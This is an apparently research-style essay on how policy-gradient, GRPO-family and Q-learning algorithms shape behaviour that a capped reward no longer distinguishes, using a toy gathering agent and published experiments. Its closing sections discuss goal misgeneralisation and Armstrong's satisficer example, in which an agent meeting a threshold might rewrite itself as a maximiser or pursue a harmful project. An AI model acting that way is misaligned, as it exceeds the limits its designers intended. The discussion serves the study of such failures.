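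On average, the pushes cancel here too. Once an episode has reached three units, later actions can't change its reward or the rewards of the other three episodes, so the group's mean and standard deviation don't depend on whether the agent then gathers or waits. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the pushes but doesn't favour either action. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* links the shared credit to higher variance in the gradient, which is the expected drawback.

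Selecting groups or responses by their rewards also preserves the cancellation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, CPPO, which drops responses with small advantages before computing the gradient. Because this selection depends only on the rewards, it treats an episode that gathered a fourth unit the same as one that waited.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step separately. A token's credit is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow, much like a return-to-go. Normalising subtracts the average reward, so a step that earns nothing after the target is met gets a negative value instead of zero. In a group of gathering episodes that each earn three points over ten steps, the average reward per step is 0.3, and a step with no reward counts as about −0.65. This makes no difference while every episode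 lasts ten steps, because once the target is met, waiting lowers the credit as much as gathering does. For a language model that can end its response, each extra step with a below-average reward would lower the credit, so the cap would act as a penalty for continuing and the model would learn to end sooner.

### When every response succeeds

If all four responses are correct, every reward is 1 and the advantage formula divides zero by zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that implementations either add a small constant to the standard deviation or skip the group. With the constant added, every advantage is zero. The gradient is zero in either case.

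The credit for each success shrinks gradually as more of the group succeeds. If a fraction $f$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 1 when half the group succeeds, 0.577 at three in four, 0.378 at seven in eight and zero when all succeed. All-correct groups also become more common as the model improves. A model that answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time gets all eight answers in a group right about 43 per cent of the time, and a model that is correct 99 per cent of the time does so about 92 per cent of the time.

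Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, measured how often every response in a group received the same reward, whether all were wrong or all were right. In two training set-ups with Qwen3 models, such groups made up roughly 30 to 99 per cent of each batch. They were most frequent at the start, when the model failed at many questions, and near the end, when it had mastered many. A model that has learned to meet its target therefore receives little further training on what it does afterwards. If it was checking its answer five times when it mastered a question, training on these groups will not break the habit.

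Le and colleagues regard the missing updates as a waste, since generating responses took about half the time of each training step. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives positive credit to groups in which every response is correct, with more credit for tokens at points where the model was less certain what to write next. It raised accuracy by an average of 4 points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. For tied actions, though, it mainly reintroduces noise, because the model's uncertainty at each point depends on the text so far and not on the token it chooses next. The expected-score argument therefore applies, and the credit cancels on average, apart from the effect of length described below.

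Some designers deliberately give credit to tokens that follow the answer. *GRAIL* (2026) weights each token by its influence on the final answer. Tokens after the answer, including the special token that ends the response, can't influence it and would receive almost no weight. *GRAIL* gives them the average weight instead. Its reason is that a model without these updates may become less certain about when to stop. The concern is plausible for any one batch, where most correct responses may end promptly and the update reinforces stopping. But equal credit also reinforces continuing whenever the model continues. Averaged over many batches, and leaving length aside, it favours neither stopping nor continuing.

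### Dividing by length

In the gathering task every episode lasts ten steps. A language model decides for itself when to finish, and extra work after a right answer makes the response longer. This matters because GRPO, in its original form, divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the contribution for one update, without clipping, as

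$$\frac{A(q, o)}{\sigma(q)} \cdot \frac{1}{|o|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $o$ the response, $A$ its reward minus the average reward, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $|o|$ the length. The credit per token now depends on whether the model stops or goes on, so the pushes no longer cancel.

Suppose a model has written its answer after 100 tokens. With equal probability, it then either ends the response or writes 100 more tokens of checking that never change the answer. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the credit per token is as follows.

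| Response | Ends at 100 tokens | Continues to 200 tokens | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0058 | +0.0029 | towards ending |
| Wrong | −0.0173 | −0.0087 | towards continuing |

The update strengthens whichever choice the model made if the answer is right and weakens it if the answer is wrong. In both cases, the effect is twice as large for ending as for continuing. Training therefore favours short answers over long ones when both are right, and long answers over short ones when both are wrong.

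Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and tested a remedy they call Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Response length rose at first under both algorithms. Under GRPO it kept rising even after the reward began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the increase. On five benchmarks, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found that all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

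Other results also link failed responses to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that learning from both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than learning from correct ones alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO tended to give longer responses when it was wrong than when it was correct. But harder questions tend to lead to both longer responses and more errors, so a difference in length alone doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is better evidence because only the algorithm changed, though it changed in two ways at once.

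Most of the growth in response length attributed to the bias occurs in failed responses, which by definition haven't met the target, so it isn't evidence of excess behaviour. Once the answer is right, the bias favours stopping. Adopting Dr. GRPO to prevent runaway length therefore also removes an average push towards brevity after success, leaving neither stopping nor continuing favoured.

Length normalisation can push correct responses to be shorter, but the push is weak for long responses, where a designer might want it most. If a model has already written 10,000 tokens, another 100 tokens of checking lower the credit per token by only 1 per cent. The push disappears when every response in the group is correct, so length normalisation stops shortening responses once the model has mastered the question.

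The two sides of the bias can also offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in the example above the three correct responses together push towards ending as strongly as the one wrong response pushes towards continuing. If the model behaved identically after right and wrong answers, these pushes would cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore considers the effect on GRPO modest. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the old and new probabilities of a whole response at once. GSPO discards far more tokens whose probabilities have changed too much than GRPO does, so successes dominate the updates and responses become steadily shorter. The same division can lengthen responses in one training run and shorten them in another, depending on which responses dominate.

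The bias also affects text that the responses share. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) considers a group in which all the responses open with the same words. The pushes on the opening cancel under equal weights, because the advantages add up to zero, but not under weights of one over length. If the three correct responses have 100 tokens each and the wrong one has 400, the total push on the opening is $3 \times 0.577/100 - 1.732/400 \approx +0.013$. If the lengths are swapped, the total is about −0.013, even though the opening is the same.

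DAPO, another group-relative algorithm, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This reduces the problem for post-target behaviour but does not quite remove it. With four responses of 100 tokens, extending one to 200 raises the total from 400 to 500, so the credit per token falls by a fifth instead of a half. In larger groups, the same extension lowers the credit per token less.

Some adjustment for length may be worth keeping. Suk and Duan prove, under their assumptions, that the learning rate must shrink as responses get longer for training to remain stable, and dividing by length has that effect. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but increases variance. Both concerns are about the size of the update, so a designer could address them with a smaller learning rate for the whole batch, which would not give short and long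 answers to the same question different weights.

### Q-learning

Q-learning has no probabilities to adjust. It keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next situation:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \eta\,\big[r_t + \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

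where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After the target, the true values of gathering and waiting are both zero, so accurate learning makes the estimates equal and leaves the choice open.

If the designer keeps the estimates in a table and starts them all at zero, those for situations beyond the target stay at zero, because every reward and every later estimate there is also zero. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first action on its list, an agent whose list begins with "gather" collects ten units, and one whose list begins with "wait" stops at three. If it breaks ties at random, an agent that reaches the target at step 3 gathers 3.5 more units on average.

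Estimates that start at small random numbers produce a more persistent preference between actions. Suppose that at the last step, with three units held, the estimate is 0.02 for gathering and −0.01 for waiting, and $\eta$ is 0.1. No situation follows, so each time the agent tries an action, the update multiplies that action's estimate by 0.9. After 50 tries of each, the estimates are about 0.0001 and −0.00005. Both are now very close to the correct value of zero, but the estimate for gathering is still higher, so the agent still gathers whenever it follows its estimates. More training shrinks the error without reversing the order. If the starting numbers were swapped, the agent would wait instead.

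High starting estimates, which designers sometimes use to encourage exploration, instead make the agent alternate between the two actions. If both estimates begin at 1, trying one action lowers its estimate to 0.9, so the agent prefers the other next time. Both estimates sink towards zero, and the agent's final preference depends on which action it tried last. Noise in the reward could also repeatedly change which action ranks higher. Estimates for earlier steps in the episode have another source of error, because each update uses the largest estimate from the next situation and passes back any overestimate there.

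In Q-learning, any difference between the estimates can decide the action, so a designer can easily misread an agent like this. If it collects ten units every time, the designer may conclude that it values them, even though the estimates differ by less than a thousandth of a point. The designer may also think an agent stops at three because of the cap, when it stops because "wait" happens to come first in the program's list of actions. Policy-gradient methods respond more gradually, because a small difference in preference makes only a small difference in probability.

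The table shows how each arrangement affects a choice that earns nothing because the agent has already met the target. These effects assume separate parameters for each situation and no additions such as clipping or entropy bonuses.

| Arrangement | Effect of a single sample | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go with an accurate baseline | None | None |
| Whole-episode return without a baseline | Strengthens whichever action the agent took | Zero |
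| Group-relative, rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, equal weight per token | Strengthens whichever action a successful response took, with credit 0.577 | Zero |
| Group-relative, rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 | None | None |
| Group-relative, rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, divided by length | Strengthens whichever action a successful response took, and more so if the response is short | Towards ending after success |
| Q-learning | Moves one action's estimate towards its target, which may itself contain error | Estimates approach a tie, and leftover error or the tie-breaking rule decides |

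## What changes behaviour that the reward does not distinguish

Once the gathering agent holds three units, an accurate algorithm gives gathering and waiting the same credit on average, but the agent's behaviour at that point can still change during training. *Drift* is a change in the probabilities of tied actions that comes from noise or the algorithm rather than the reward. Some sources of drift favour neither action, some consistently favour continuing to gather, and some strengthen whatever tendency the agent already has.

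### Noise that builds up into a habit

Suppose the algorithm credits each action with the whole episode's return, so every choice after the third unit gets a credit of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's preference for gathering moves up or down after each visit. The average movement is zero, but the movements accumulate like a random walk. An agent that starts at even odds takes roughly 70 visits, on average, to reach a 90 per cent probability of either gathering or waiting. With a credit of 1, it takes roughly 600. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can therefore end with opposite habits. With an accurate baseline, the credit is zero, so these visits don't change the preference.

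An agent is more likely to develop a strong preference for a behaviour it already favours. An agent that begins by gathering 70 per cent of the time will reach 90 per cent gathering before 90 per cent waiting in about 69 per cent of runs.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the baseline affects how readily a policy settles on one action. They studied bandits, which are tasks with a single choice among several actions, or arms. Their main algorithm was the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update. For the kind of policy in the gathering example, taking action $a$ changes the preference for it by

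$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r(a)$ the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\pi(a)$ the action's probability. If the baseline is below the reward, the action becomes more likely, however poor it is. The agent then takes it more often, and each repetition strengthens it again. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A baseline above the reward has the opposite effect. It weakens whichever action the agent has just taken, so the agent keeps trying the alternatives.

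Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one lower and one higher, that produced equally noisy updates. The three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with a strong preference for the worst. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best arm, but some with the lower baseline settled on the arm that gave 0.7. In another experiment, two arms gave rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. The share of 100 runs in which the agent settled on the arm that gave 0 rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the updates got larger.

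In both experiments, the agent got stuck on one arm even though the reward favoured another. After the target is reached, the reward no longer favours any action, so it does even less to correct a habit. Under the ordinary policy gradient, updates shrink as one action comes to dominate, so a habit need not be permanent, but it can last a long time. An agent that gathers 99 per cent of the time tries waiting only about once in 100 visits.

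GRPO meets the condition for committal behaviour whenever a group contains both successes and failures. Only successful episodes get past the target, and all their actions get positive credit, including those taken after the target. Most of the resulting drift should therefore happen while the agent still sometimes fails.

The drift also tends to stop before either action becomes certain. A policy's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its probability, and is highest at even odds and zero when one action is certain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how random rewards affect a choice between two actions. On average, random rewards lower entropy when the likelier action has a probability below 82.4 per cent and raise entropy when the probability is higher. Random rewards alone therefore tend to turn an even choice into a clear preference, without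 favouring either stopping or continuing.

### Habits carried over by shared weights

In the examples so far, each situation has its own parameters. A neural network uses many of the same weights in every situation, so what it learns before it reaches the target also affects what it does afterwards.

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Let the preference gap for gathering when the agent holds $n$ units be

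$$z_n = u + v_n,$$

where all situations share $u$ and only one uses $v_n$. Everything starts at zero, which gives even odds. Reward then strengthens gathering at zero, one and two units until each gap reaches 4, a 98 per cent probability of gathering. Each update changes $u$ and the relevant $v_n$ by the same amount, so $u$ collects the updates from all three situations. If the three situations received equal pushes, $u$ ends at 3 and $v_0$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ at 1.

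At three units, $v_3$ is still zero because the reward never changed it. The gap is therefore 3, and the agent gathers a fourth unit 95 per cent of the time, although no update reinforced this choice. With an accurate baseline, nothing that happens at three units will correct this.

Carry-over therefore makes the agent more likely to continue after reaching the target when the network represents the situations before and after it similarly. It could make the agent more likely to stop if the agent had learned to wait in similar situations, perhaps in another task.

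An experiment on a language model suggests that such effects can be large. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with a reward of 1 for any response that put something in an answer box, right or wrong. This reward is capped, and it doesn't depend on whether the response contains code. The researchers tested the model on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. After 150 training steps, 93 per cent did.

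The change carried over from the training problems to new ones. The reward may not have treated responses with and without code equally, because those with code may have filled the answer box more reliably. If so, some of the increase was ordinary reinforcement.

### Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and weight decay

Designers often add terms to the reward or the update to keep training stable. These terms may be too weak to affect rewarded behaviour much, but once the agent reaches the target, the reward no longer offsets their effect.

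An *entropy bonus* adds $\beta$ times the policy's entropy to the objective, usually to keep the agent exploring. With one step left, the best gap between gathering and waiting is

$$z = \frac{q_{\text{gather}} - q_{\text{wait}}}{\beta},$$

where $q$ is the value of each action. With $\beta = 0.01$ and two units in hand, the gap is 100 and the agent gathers with near certainty. With three units the values are equal, so the gap is zero and the agent tosses a coin. With seven steps left, it will almost never stop cleanly.

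With two actions, an entropy bonus favours neither, but it prevents the agent from stopping reliably. With many actions, it can favour continuing, since there may be more ways to continue than to stop. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and usually only one or a few of them end the response. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that entropy regularisation applies the same pressure whatever the structure of the reward.

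A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With one step left and a penalty weight of $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

When the actions are tied, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same holds for a whole sequence of later actions, provided none of them can change the reward. A KL penalty therefore favours whatever the starting model did, whether that was stopping or continuing. It also works against carry-over, at least in situations that come up during training. If the starting model gathered a fourth unit 10 per cent of the time and shared weights have raised this to 95 per cent,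 the penalty will pull the rate back towards 10 per cent.

Some training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty. Le et al. and Chen et al. did so, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* sets its weight to zero as standard practice. Nothing in such runs explicitly keeps tied behaviour near its starting point.

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Training can restore the weights that increase reward, but the others keep shrinking, which tends to leave a simpler rule. Suppose that earlier training, with a penalty for excess, taught the gathering agent to stop at three units by setting $v_3$ to −7. With $u$ at 3, the gap at three units is −4, and the agent gathers a fourth unit only 2 per cent of the time. The designer then removes the penalty and continues training with a capped reward. The reward keeps $u$ from decaying far, but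 nothing maintains $v_3$. As $v_3$ decays towards zero, the agent returns to gathering a fourth unit about 95 per cent of the time.

In this case weight decay favours continuing, because gathering regardless of the count is the simpler rule. It would favour stopping if waiting regardless of the count were the simpler rule.

Weight decay may be too slow to matter when fine-tuning a language model. In common optimisers, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. The larger run by Le and colleagues had 1,056 steps and a learning rate of one millionth, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the total shrinkage would be about 0.01 per cent. If an agent were trained from scratch with the same coefficient, a learning rate a thousand times higher and a hundred times as many steps, decay would remove almost all of a weight that the reward did not maintain.

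### Clipping and normalisation

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same batch of episodes. To keep the policy from moving too far, they limit the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probabilities. The contribution of an action with advantage $\hat{A}$ is

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. An action with positive credit then stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by 20 per cent.

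The limit affects rare actions more than common ones. Suppose the agent gathers 90 per cent of the time when it holds three units. The probability of gathering can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 100 per cent. The probability of waiting starts at 10 per cent and reaches the limit at 12 per cent.

This stops the updates for the two actions from cancelling out on average. Suppose that without clipping, the updates from a batch would raise the gap by 0.05 if the agent had gathered and lower it by 0.45 if it had waited. The average change would be $0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0$. With clipping, the updates after waiting stop when the probability of waiting reaches 12 per cent, which lowers the gap by only about 0.2. The average change is then about 0.02, so the agent becomes more likely to gather.

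If the agent mostly waited, the same limit would make waiting more likely. Clipping therefore favours whichever action is already more common, so it pushes the agent to continue if shared weights have already made gathering common. Raising the upper limit weakens the effect. Le and colleagues used 0.28, which would let waiting rise to 12.8 per cent. The first update from a batch is never clipped, because the old and new probabilities are still equal.

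Normalisation can make a tiny difference in reward matter as much as the difference between success and failure. Suppose four episodes all reach the target, but the scorer gives them 1, 1, 1 and 1.001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last episode an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same values as if only the last episode had succeeded. If the extra 0.001 is noise unrelated to gathering, normalisation makes behaviour drift faster but in no consistent direction. If it comes from a forgotten bonus for each successful grab, normalisation turns a negligible incentive into a strong one to keep gathering.

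### Training on random rewards

Random rewards provide a large-scale test of these effects. If a program gives each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, every response has the same expected reward, so the true expected gradient is zero. Any consistent change in the model must come from something other than the reward.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. The share of answers containing code rose from 65 per cent to as much as 95.6 per cent. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and those without code 28.0 per cent, so a shift towards code could account for much of the improvement.

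The probability of reward made little difference to the final accuracy. Shao and colleagues also tried 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. A reward that was always zero changed nothing, since equal rewards give zero advantage. With a probability of 0.001 and groups of 16, the size that Chen and colleagues used to repeat the coin-toss experiment, about 98 per cent of groups would contain no reward and produce no update. In a group with one reward, however, normalisation would give the rewarded response an advantage of 3.9.

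Other models mostly did not benefit. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest written after its training data ended, where the incorrect, random and other substitute rewards changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* offered clipping as a hypothesis but left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues name clipping as the explanation, arguing that it amplifies habits the model already has, such as writing code, which happen to help this model with mathematics. To test this, they removed clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch so that the clipping limit never applied. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code writing and accuracy over 650 steps. In further runs without clipping,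 performance improved or worsened by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to compare learning algorithms on the same model. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, follows the true policy gradient. REBEL, which fits changes in the policy to differences in reward, approximates the natural policy gradient. Under both, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, but not always upwards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

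They also ran the algorithms on a bandit whose two arms had the same average reward, which is very close to the gathering agent's choice after the third unit. GRPO shifted towards whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start, while the plain policy gradient showed no such tendency.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping does not explain the gains in accuracy. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They estimate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and could fall when they left it on. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and performance dropped sharply.

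| Experiment | With clipping | Without clipping | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Code and accuracy rise | Results vary by chance | Clipping amplifies existing habits |
| Oertell and colleagues | Accuracy rises or falls under PPO and GRPO | Accuracy stays flat under RLOO and REBEL | Clipping and normalisation depart from the true gradient |
| Chen and colleagues | Entropy falls, and accuracy can fall | Entropy rises, and accuracy often rises | Random rewards do less damage to stronger models |

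The estimate by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence than their experiments. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal points in random directions and largely cancels over time. A consistent push adds up, so one that is a seventeenth the size of the unclipped signal would match its cumulative effect after about 300 updates.

Their own explanation is based on how much credit correct responses lose when a coin toss replaces the true reward. They calculate that this loss is smaller for a model that is usually right, which may explain why stronger models train more smoothly. But under random rewards the expected credit for correct responses is zero for strong and weak models alike, so the calculation doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

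Memorised test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The review describes the dispute as unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

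When behaviours earn equal reward, the direction in which clipping moves the policy matters more than the cause of the accuracy gains. The three sets of experiments largely agree that clipping favours behaviour that was already likely. Code became more common in a model that already wrote a lot of it, GRPO favoured the likelier of two equally rewarded arms, and entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. If an agent already tends to continue after reaching the target, clipping is likely to strengthen that tendency.

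Experiments with random rewards probably overstate how much an agent's behaviour will drift once it has mastered its task. When a coin toss sets the reward for each response, almost every group contains both zeros and ones, so the updates never stop. With a capped reward, updates become rarer as the agent succeeds more often. The experiments are a better guide to the earlier period, when the agent still fails regularly.

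### Giving a signal to groups that all succeed

Groups with identical rewards are common. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports average rates of 28 to 45 per cent with GRPO, for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and groups of eight responses. The smallest model had the highest rate. Le and colleagues mostly measured higher rates, perhaps partly because the training problems in *Advantage Collapse* were of intermediate difficulty and so less likely to produce identical rewards.

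When every response to a question succeeds, GRPO gets no signal from that question to change the equally rewarded behaviours. Those behaviours can still change through training on other questions, which updates the same weights, or through methods that compensate for the missing signal.

One remedy is to discard the uniform groups and generate more until the batch is full. Tied behaviour on mastered questions then gets no direct credit, but harder questions replace the mastered ones, so carry-over may increase. In experiments by Le and colleagues, this method also needed 2.5 to 5.3 times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates.

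*Advantage Collapse* proposes adding *virtual rewards* to uniform groups. These belong to no actual response and only affect the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose half the groups in a batch are uniform and the algorithm intervenes. A group of eight correct responses then gets six virtual rewards, spread evenly from 1/7 to 6/7. The mean falls from 1 to 0.79, and each correct response gets an advantage of about 0.73. This is almost twice the 0.38 that a correct response gets under GRPO when seven out of eight succeed. A question the model has mastered can therefore influence it more than one it still sometimes gets wrong.

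The method reduced the rate of uniform groups to between 11 and 18 per cent and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO. But it also gives positive credit to everything the model does after reaching the right answer. The resulting updates cancel on average across continuations of equal length, though noise and clipping can again reinforce existing habits. The method also keeps GRPO's division by response length, so virtual rewards restore the push towards ending the response, which otherwise disappears once every response in a group is correct.

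In RL-ZVP, Le and colleagues set each token's credit in an all-correct group to 0.1 times the entropy at that token. This signal from mastered questions was useful, since removing it while keeping the credit for all-wrong groups lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 49.9 to 47.3 per cent. GRPO averaged 46.8 per cent.

With RL-ZVP, entropy fell steadily during training and responses grew longer. Le and colleagues interpret this as more confident and thorough reasoning, and the higher accuracy gives this some support. But they don't report how much of the extra length came after the model had found the right answer, or whether the credit for all-correct groups caused it. Their implementation weights tokens equally across responses, so it lacks most of the pressure towards shorter responses that virtual rewards restore. So although RL-ZVP and virtual rewards both address the same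 missing signal, they could move behaviour after the target is reached in opposite directions, even with the same capped reward.

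## Predicting what the policy does outside training

Once training is over, the designer has to predict how the gathering agent will behave in situations it has not met. Knowing that it earns the full reward narrows the prediction surprisingly little. Suppose a lamp in the gathering area comes on when the agent picks up its third unit. Each of these rules then earns all 3 points in training:

- the *count rule*: gather until three units are in hand, then wait
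- the *always-gather rule*: gather at every step
- the *lamp rule*: gather until the lamp comes on, then wait

The rules part company when the episode gets longer, the target changes or the lamp stops marking the third unit.

| Situation | Count rule | Always-gather rule | Lamp rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ten steps | 3 units, 3 points | 10 units, 3 points | 3 units, 3 points |
| Twenty steps | 3 units, 3 points | 20 units, 3 points | 3 units, 3 points |
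| Target raised to five, lamp still comes on at three | 3 units, 3 points | 10 units, 5 points | 3 units, 3 points |
| Target raised to five, lamp comes on at five | 3 units, 3 points | 10 units, 5 points | 5 units, 5 points |
| Lamp broken and always off | 3 units, 3 points | 10 units, 3 points | 10 units, 3 points |
| Lamp on from the start | 3 units, 3 points | 10 units, 3 points | 0 units, 0 points |

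The count rule and the lamp rule produce exactly the same actions in training, so training data cannot show which one the agent has learned. The always-gather rule produces different actions but earns the same score. That difference in actions disappears if each episode ends as soon as the agent picks up the third unit, because training then contains no examples of what the agent does after reaching the target.

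The always-gather rule is also the only one of the three that earns every available point in every row. A designer who tested the agent in new situations and looked only at its score would therefore rate the most excessive rule as the most reliable.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The lamp rule is an example of a failure described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had always earned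 the same reward in training, much as the lamp and the third unit always coincide in the gathering task.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed one. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

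Later work has looked for remedies that need fewer informative examples. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on levels with moved coins, even without reward information there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. The paper's alternative is to train the agent to minimise its largest *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. This is provably robust, because a rare situation counts as much as a common one if the agent does badly in it.

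These remedies can rule out the lamp rule, but they can't rule out a policy of always gathering. They work in CoinRun because an agent that runs past the coin loses 10 points. An agent that gathers a fourth unit loses nothing, so its regret is zero in every row of the table. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as misgeneralisation only if it earns a low reward in the new environment, so by their definition an agent that gathers twenty units in twenty steps hasn't misgeneralised.

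Varying the target during training can even encourage excess. Suppose the target is sometimes three units and sometimes five, and the agent can't see which applies. Only rules that gather at least five units earn the full reward every time, so the agent learns to gather two surplus units whenever the target is three. If the agent can see the target, a rule that gathers exactly that number also earns the full reward every time, but a rule that never stops gathering earns just as much.

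### Reasons to expect the agent to stop

An agent that pursues the reward itself has no reason either to gather a fourth unit or to wait, so very small incentives determine what it does. If it subtracts 0.001 points for the effort of gathering each unit, it will stop at three. If it also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that one of its units failed to register, a fourth adds 0.01 points in expectation, which outweighs the effort, and it will gather again.

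Waiting may also be the agent's default. A language model has been trained on many texts that end soon after an answer, so it may finish promptly without being rewarded for it, and a KL penalty would help preserve this tendency. An agent trained from scratch lacks this tendency. The gathering agent starts by choosing at random, and gathering is the first behaviour it learns.

The argument from simplicity for the count rule, "stop at three", is weaker. Even if networks tend to learn the simplest rule that earns the reward, always gathering is simpler because it requires neither a count nor a comparison. The count rule is a strong candidate only if other evidence, such as the agent reliably waiting in training, rules out always gathering. Even then, the agent could have learned the lamp rule instead, since a network that reads pixels may detect a bright light more easily than a number.

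It is also hard to guess in advance which features will be simple for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Both studies used PPO and networks that read pixels. If such similar set-ups can favour different features, a designer can't confidently predict from simplicity alone whether an agent will attend to the count or the lamp.

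### Satisficers and undefined behaviour

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, whereas a *maximiser* looks for the best one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first rewrite itself as a maximiser of almost anything or carry out an enormous and harmful project. All these plans meet the threshold. The threshold doesn't limit the agent to the minimum effort people expect of a satisficer, so a designer who wants that limit has to add it.

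The gathering task shows that a threshold can leave much of an agent's behaviour undetermined. A satisficer that chose uniformly at random among the ten-step sequences that earn 3 points would gather 5.2 units on average.

Some readers replied that real agents care about time and effort. For example, a worker who would rather be writing fiction makes just enough paperclips to keep the job. This explains well why people stop, but it supports Armstrong's conclusion, because the worker stops due to a preference for writing rather than the threshold itself.

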